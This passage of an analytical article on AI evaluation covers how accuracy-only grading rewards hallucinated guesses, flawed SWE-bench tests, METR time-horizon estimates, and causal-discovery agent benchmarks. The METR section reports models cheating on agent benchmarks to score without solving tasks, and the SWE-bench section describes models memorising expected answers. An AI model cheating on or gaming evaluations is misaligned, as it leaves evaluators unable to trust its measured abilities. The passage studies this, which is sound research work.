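The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges another exception. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though most real publications appear in many places. Rarity does not explain those errors well, and the researchers suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

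### Grading that rewards guesses

The second part of the argument is that later training has not removed these errors because most benchmarks reward guessing. They give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

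OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for a general audience, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column of the table shows what each model would score if 1 point were deducted for each error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
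| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it makes nearly three times as many errors as the other model. With a penalty of L points per error, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and the other model scores 22 − 26L, so any penalty above 2/49, or about 0.04 points, reverses the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t with each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. In the courier example, a penalty of k points made answering worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeded k/(1 + k). Setting k to t/(1 − t) makes that cutoff equal to t, the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake) and 9 points for 90%.

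### What happened when the grading changed

In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell in the table gives the average score without this check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | 1-point penalty, not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | 1-point penalty, stated |
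|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. When errors are penalized, the check raises every score, whether or not the question mentions the penalty. The penalty therefore matters more to the developer's decision than announcing it does. The small gains in the column where models were told to guess are less informative because the models got a second chance. They could not decline to answer, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead.

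Announcing the rule changed the models' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the instructions told it to guess, without any change in its knowledge. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had never answered, even though the instructions stated the reward for declining. Stating a threshold is therefore not enough if a model's estimate of its chances of being right is inaccurate.

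That result gives some support to *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which argues that better benchmarks cannot fix hallucination because a language model cannot detect when it lacks the facts. The strong form of this claim seems wrong. The check used only the model's own answers and still reduced errors in all four models, so those answers contain some information about what the model knows.

Unlike these tests, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) retrained models. It reports that a moderate reward for declining to answer can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Like the GraphCast experiment, it changed the training target, and its result suggests that the target is one cause of confident errors. The retraining does not give the models the missing facts, so they decline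 questions they might have answered with a web search.

The claim that leaderboards sustain hallucination is harder to establish. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, even though most benchmarks still reward guessing. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions and scored slightly lower on accuracy as a result, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that new scoring rules affect training directly only when a benchmark is also used as training data, and that they do not replace training a model to be honest.

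### Coding tasks with faulty tests

One of the ten benchmarks, SWE-bench, gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem in it. The model changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 tasks. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some of the tasks were in the training data of leading models.

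The auditors chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are flawed, which is enough to distort a comparison between strong models.

Some tests fail a correct solution because they require a detail that the description leaves out. For example, a task might ask a model to make a calendar program accept 29 February, while the hidden test calls a new function named "check_leap_day". A model that fixes the fault but gives the function another name fails the test. Either adding the name to the description or changing the test to accept any name would solve the problem. The better remedy depends on the goal. The description lacks necessary information if other software has to call the function by that name, but the test is a bad proxy metric if users only want the calendar to work.

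Training on the answers raises scores and can hide the effect of flawed tests, which lower them. Suppose a model solves every task correctly but fails all 82 flawed tests, so it scores 83.6%. A second model is no better at programming but has memorised the expected answers to half of the flawed tasks. It scores 91.8%, and its developers may conclude that they have made progress on hard problems.

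Researchers could separate the two effects by adding the unstated details to the descriptions and running the same model again. If the model then solves a task it had failed before, it had failed for lack of information. They could check for memorised answers by testing the model on tasks written after its training ended, although a lower score might also mean that the new tasks are harder. A replacement benchmark would still need such checks. SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, had its own audit in July 2026.

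### When a model cheats

People have obtained full scores on some agent benchmarks without solving the tasks, so evaluators must decide how to count runs in which a model cheats. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length half of the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

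Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, and it succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 35 and cheats in 25. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if evaluators leave those attempts out, and 65% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon under the first rule and shorter under the other two. If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule can change the horizon a lot.

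The highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and its information were the same. METR does not consider the figures robust and regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The strictest rule is probably closest to the goal for someone who wants work done honestly, but it may also count against a model that cheated on a task it could have completed properly.

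### Agents that must find a hidden mechanism

In some newer benchmarks, the missing variable is part of the task. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to design a drone by deciding how much protection to give each of seven parts. The agent sees damage only on drones that return. In one family of scenarios, bad weather can destroy the antenna, but a working antenna makes the drone easier for enemies to detect. Most drones that return therefore have a damaged antenna, which may lead the agent to protect the antenna and lose more drones. In the other family, an unrecorded level of electromagnetic interference affects both the drones' altitude and their chance of failure. The agent can test up to 200 drones in ten batches, then submits one design, which the researchers test on 1,000 drones.

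*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests agents on simulated systems from 20 fields. In one, two animal populations appear to compete directly but affect each other only through two food stores that no instrument records. The agent runs experiments within a budget and writes a small program that specifies which variables exist and how they interact. An automatic procedure estimates the program's coefficients. For most of the systems, the success criterion is an error on new experiments of less than a tenth of the system's variation. These experiments include unfamiliar interventions and much longer runs.

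*NatureBench* (2026) hides the published method instead of a variable. It turns 90 papers, chosen from about 5,500 in ten Nature-family journals, into tasks. Agents receive the data and the measure of success but cannot search the web.

| Benchmark | Tasks and models | Best model | Its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGame | 14 scenarios, 30 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% of drones survive |
| Unsatz | 80 systems, 9 models | GPT-6 Astra | Solves 48 systems (60%) |
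| NatureBench | 90 tasks, 12 agents | Claude Opus 4.7 | Clearly beats the published result on 17.8% of tasks |

In CausalGame, the best possible designs give survival rates of 78% to 85%, and submitting the starting design unchanged gives 49%. In Unsatz, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38 systems, and the other seven models each solved between 17 and 24. In NatureBench, the best agent matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of the tasks.

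### Would more information have helped?

If agents fail because a variable is hidden, revealing it should help. In CausalGame, Chen and colleagues gave agents balanced samples instead of samples containing only the drones that returned. Average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% when the agents ran their own experiments, and from 65.4% to 72.6% when they received all the data at once. The distorted sample therefore explains a substantial part of the shortfall, but even agents given balanced samples did not reach the best possible survival rate.

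The evidence from Unsatz points more strongly to the agents as the cause of failure. Four of them repeated 18 of the tasks with every hidden variable recorded, and 55 of the 72 attempts still failed. Recording the variables may have helped somewhat, but it was not enough. Agents that identified the right variables often got the equations wrong.

Ji and colleagues also fitted the true program's coefficients to data from the experiments that agents ran in their 490 failed attempts. The fitted program passed the final tests in 268 cases (55%). They conclude that most of the failures come from choosing the wrong structure, not from a lack of data. This is slightly too strong, because an experiment can provide enough data to estimate the right program's coefficients but not enough to distinguish that program from its rivals. Similarly, Mendel's original cross could not separate two explanations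 of the same ratio. In some of the 268 cases, the agent may have needed different experiments to find the right structure.

A second comparison partly resolves this doubt. For systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved, Ji and colleagues fitted the failed agents' programs to data from Astra's experiments. Only 11 of 197 programs then passed. Better data did not fix programs with the wrong structure, although an agent that had seen those data from the start might have written a different program.

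Agents also did better on a new system when they began with a correct program for a related one. They succeeded in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without a correct program. On control systems that lacked the shared mechanism, the two groups succeeded in 2 of 42 and 1 of 64 attempts, so the benefit seems to come from knowing the mechanism. But some agents in the first group had found the program themselves and may have been more capable.

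In NatureBench, a missing variable is unlikely to explain why an agent falls short of the published result, because the published method started from the same data. An analysis of 900 runs attributes 45.1% of the failures to a wrong choice of method and 24.4% to too little computing time. When agents succeeded, they most often turned the problem into a familiar prediction task. The benchmark favours such problems because it includes only papers whose results a program could score.

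### Do the agents look for what is hidden?

CausalGame and Unsatz both let agents gather evidence about the hidden mechanism. In many Unsatz tasks, an agent can buy an exact reading of a hidden variable at one moment. It can also find out how many hidden variables there are, because a request for a third returns nothing if only two exist. Never buying these readings is a failure to look, which is a different problem from buying them and still writing the wrong equations.

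Most agents in CausalGame did not explain their designs in terms of the hidden mechanism. Chen and colleagues had three language models grade the explanations, and report that only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. They also class 24.1% of the sessions with experiments as showing some causal reasoning, though with an average of under 8% of the available marks. The two counts are not entirely consistent, and the graders' agreement on causal reasoning was moderate. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help.

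The record of what agents tried is harder to interpret. In 74.4% of 504 sessions, the agent tested no more than two levels of protection for at least one part of the drone. An agent with ten batches and seven parts cannot vary everything, and keeping some parts fixed is a normal way to isolate the effect of another, so this does not necessarily show a failure to explore, as Chen and colleagues claim. In 9.7% of sessions, agents failed more clearly: they tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a strongly protected one. One agent had seen 70% of its drones survive with the weaker antenna. With 20 drones in a batch, that rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so an agent could easily mistake a good design for a lucky one.

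Among sessions with survival rates of 75% to 85% during testing, the final rate averaged 4.5 points below the testing rate when the agent had not identified the mechanism, and 3 points above it when the agent had. The regressional Goodhart effect would produce such a drop, since an agent that keeps its best batch is partly selecting for luck. Few agents identified the mechanism, so one side of this comparison is a small group.

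In Unsatz, a proxy metric misled the agents during their own investigations. After each experiment, they could see how well their program fitted the data they had bought, and they tended to keep revisions that improved this fit over revisions that predicted better. For a pair of animal populations, DeepSeek reduced its error on the purchased data by 76% between its first and final programs. But the final program's predictions diverged when the researchers started both populations above the range DeepSeek had been able to test. The agents could not hold out some of the data to test a revision, because the benchmark's fitting procedure uses every experiment an agent has bought and agents cannot run code of their own.

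Language models may be poor at this kind of search partly because of what scientists publish. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientific papers omit most failed experiments and much practical knowledge, such as which published procedures need undocumented adjustments. It cites a study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. Because that comparison was with chemists rather than with a model trained only on successes, it does not show how much the failures helped. The paper also cites simulated investigations in which language models extended known results but consistently missed signs that they should abandon a hypothesis.

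Researchers could test whether agents fail because a variable is hidden or because they do not look for it. In CausalGame, they could compare four groups of agents: one told that the returning drones are not a fair sample, one given the damage records of every drone, one given both, and one given neither. If the warning alone improved survival as much as the full records did, the agents could already have found what they needed but had not thought to look.
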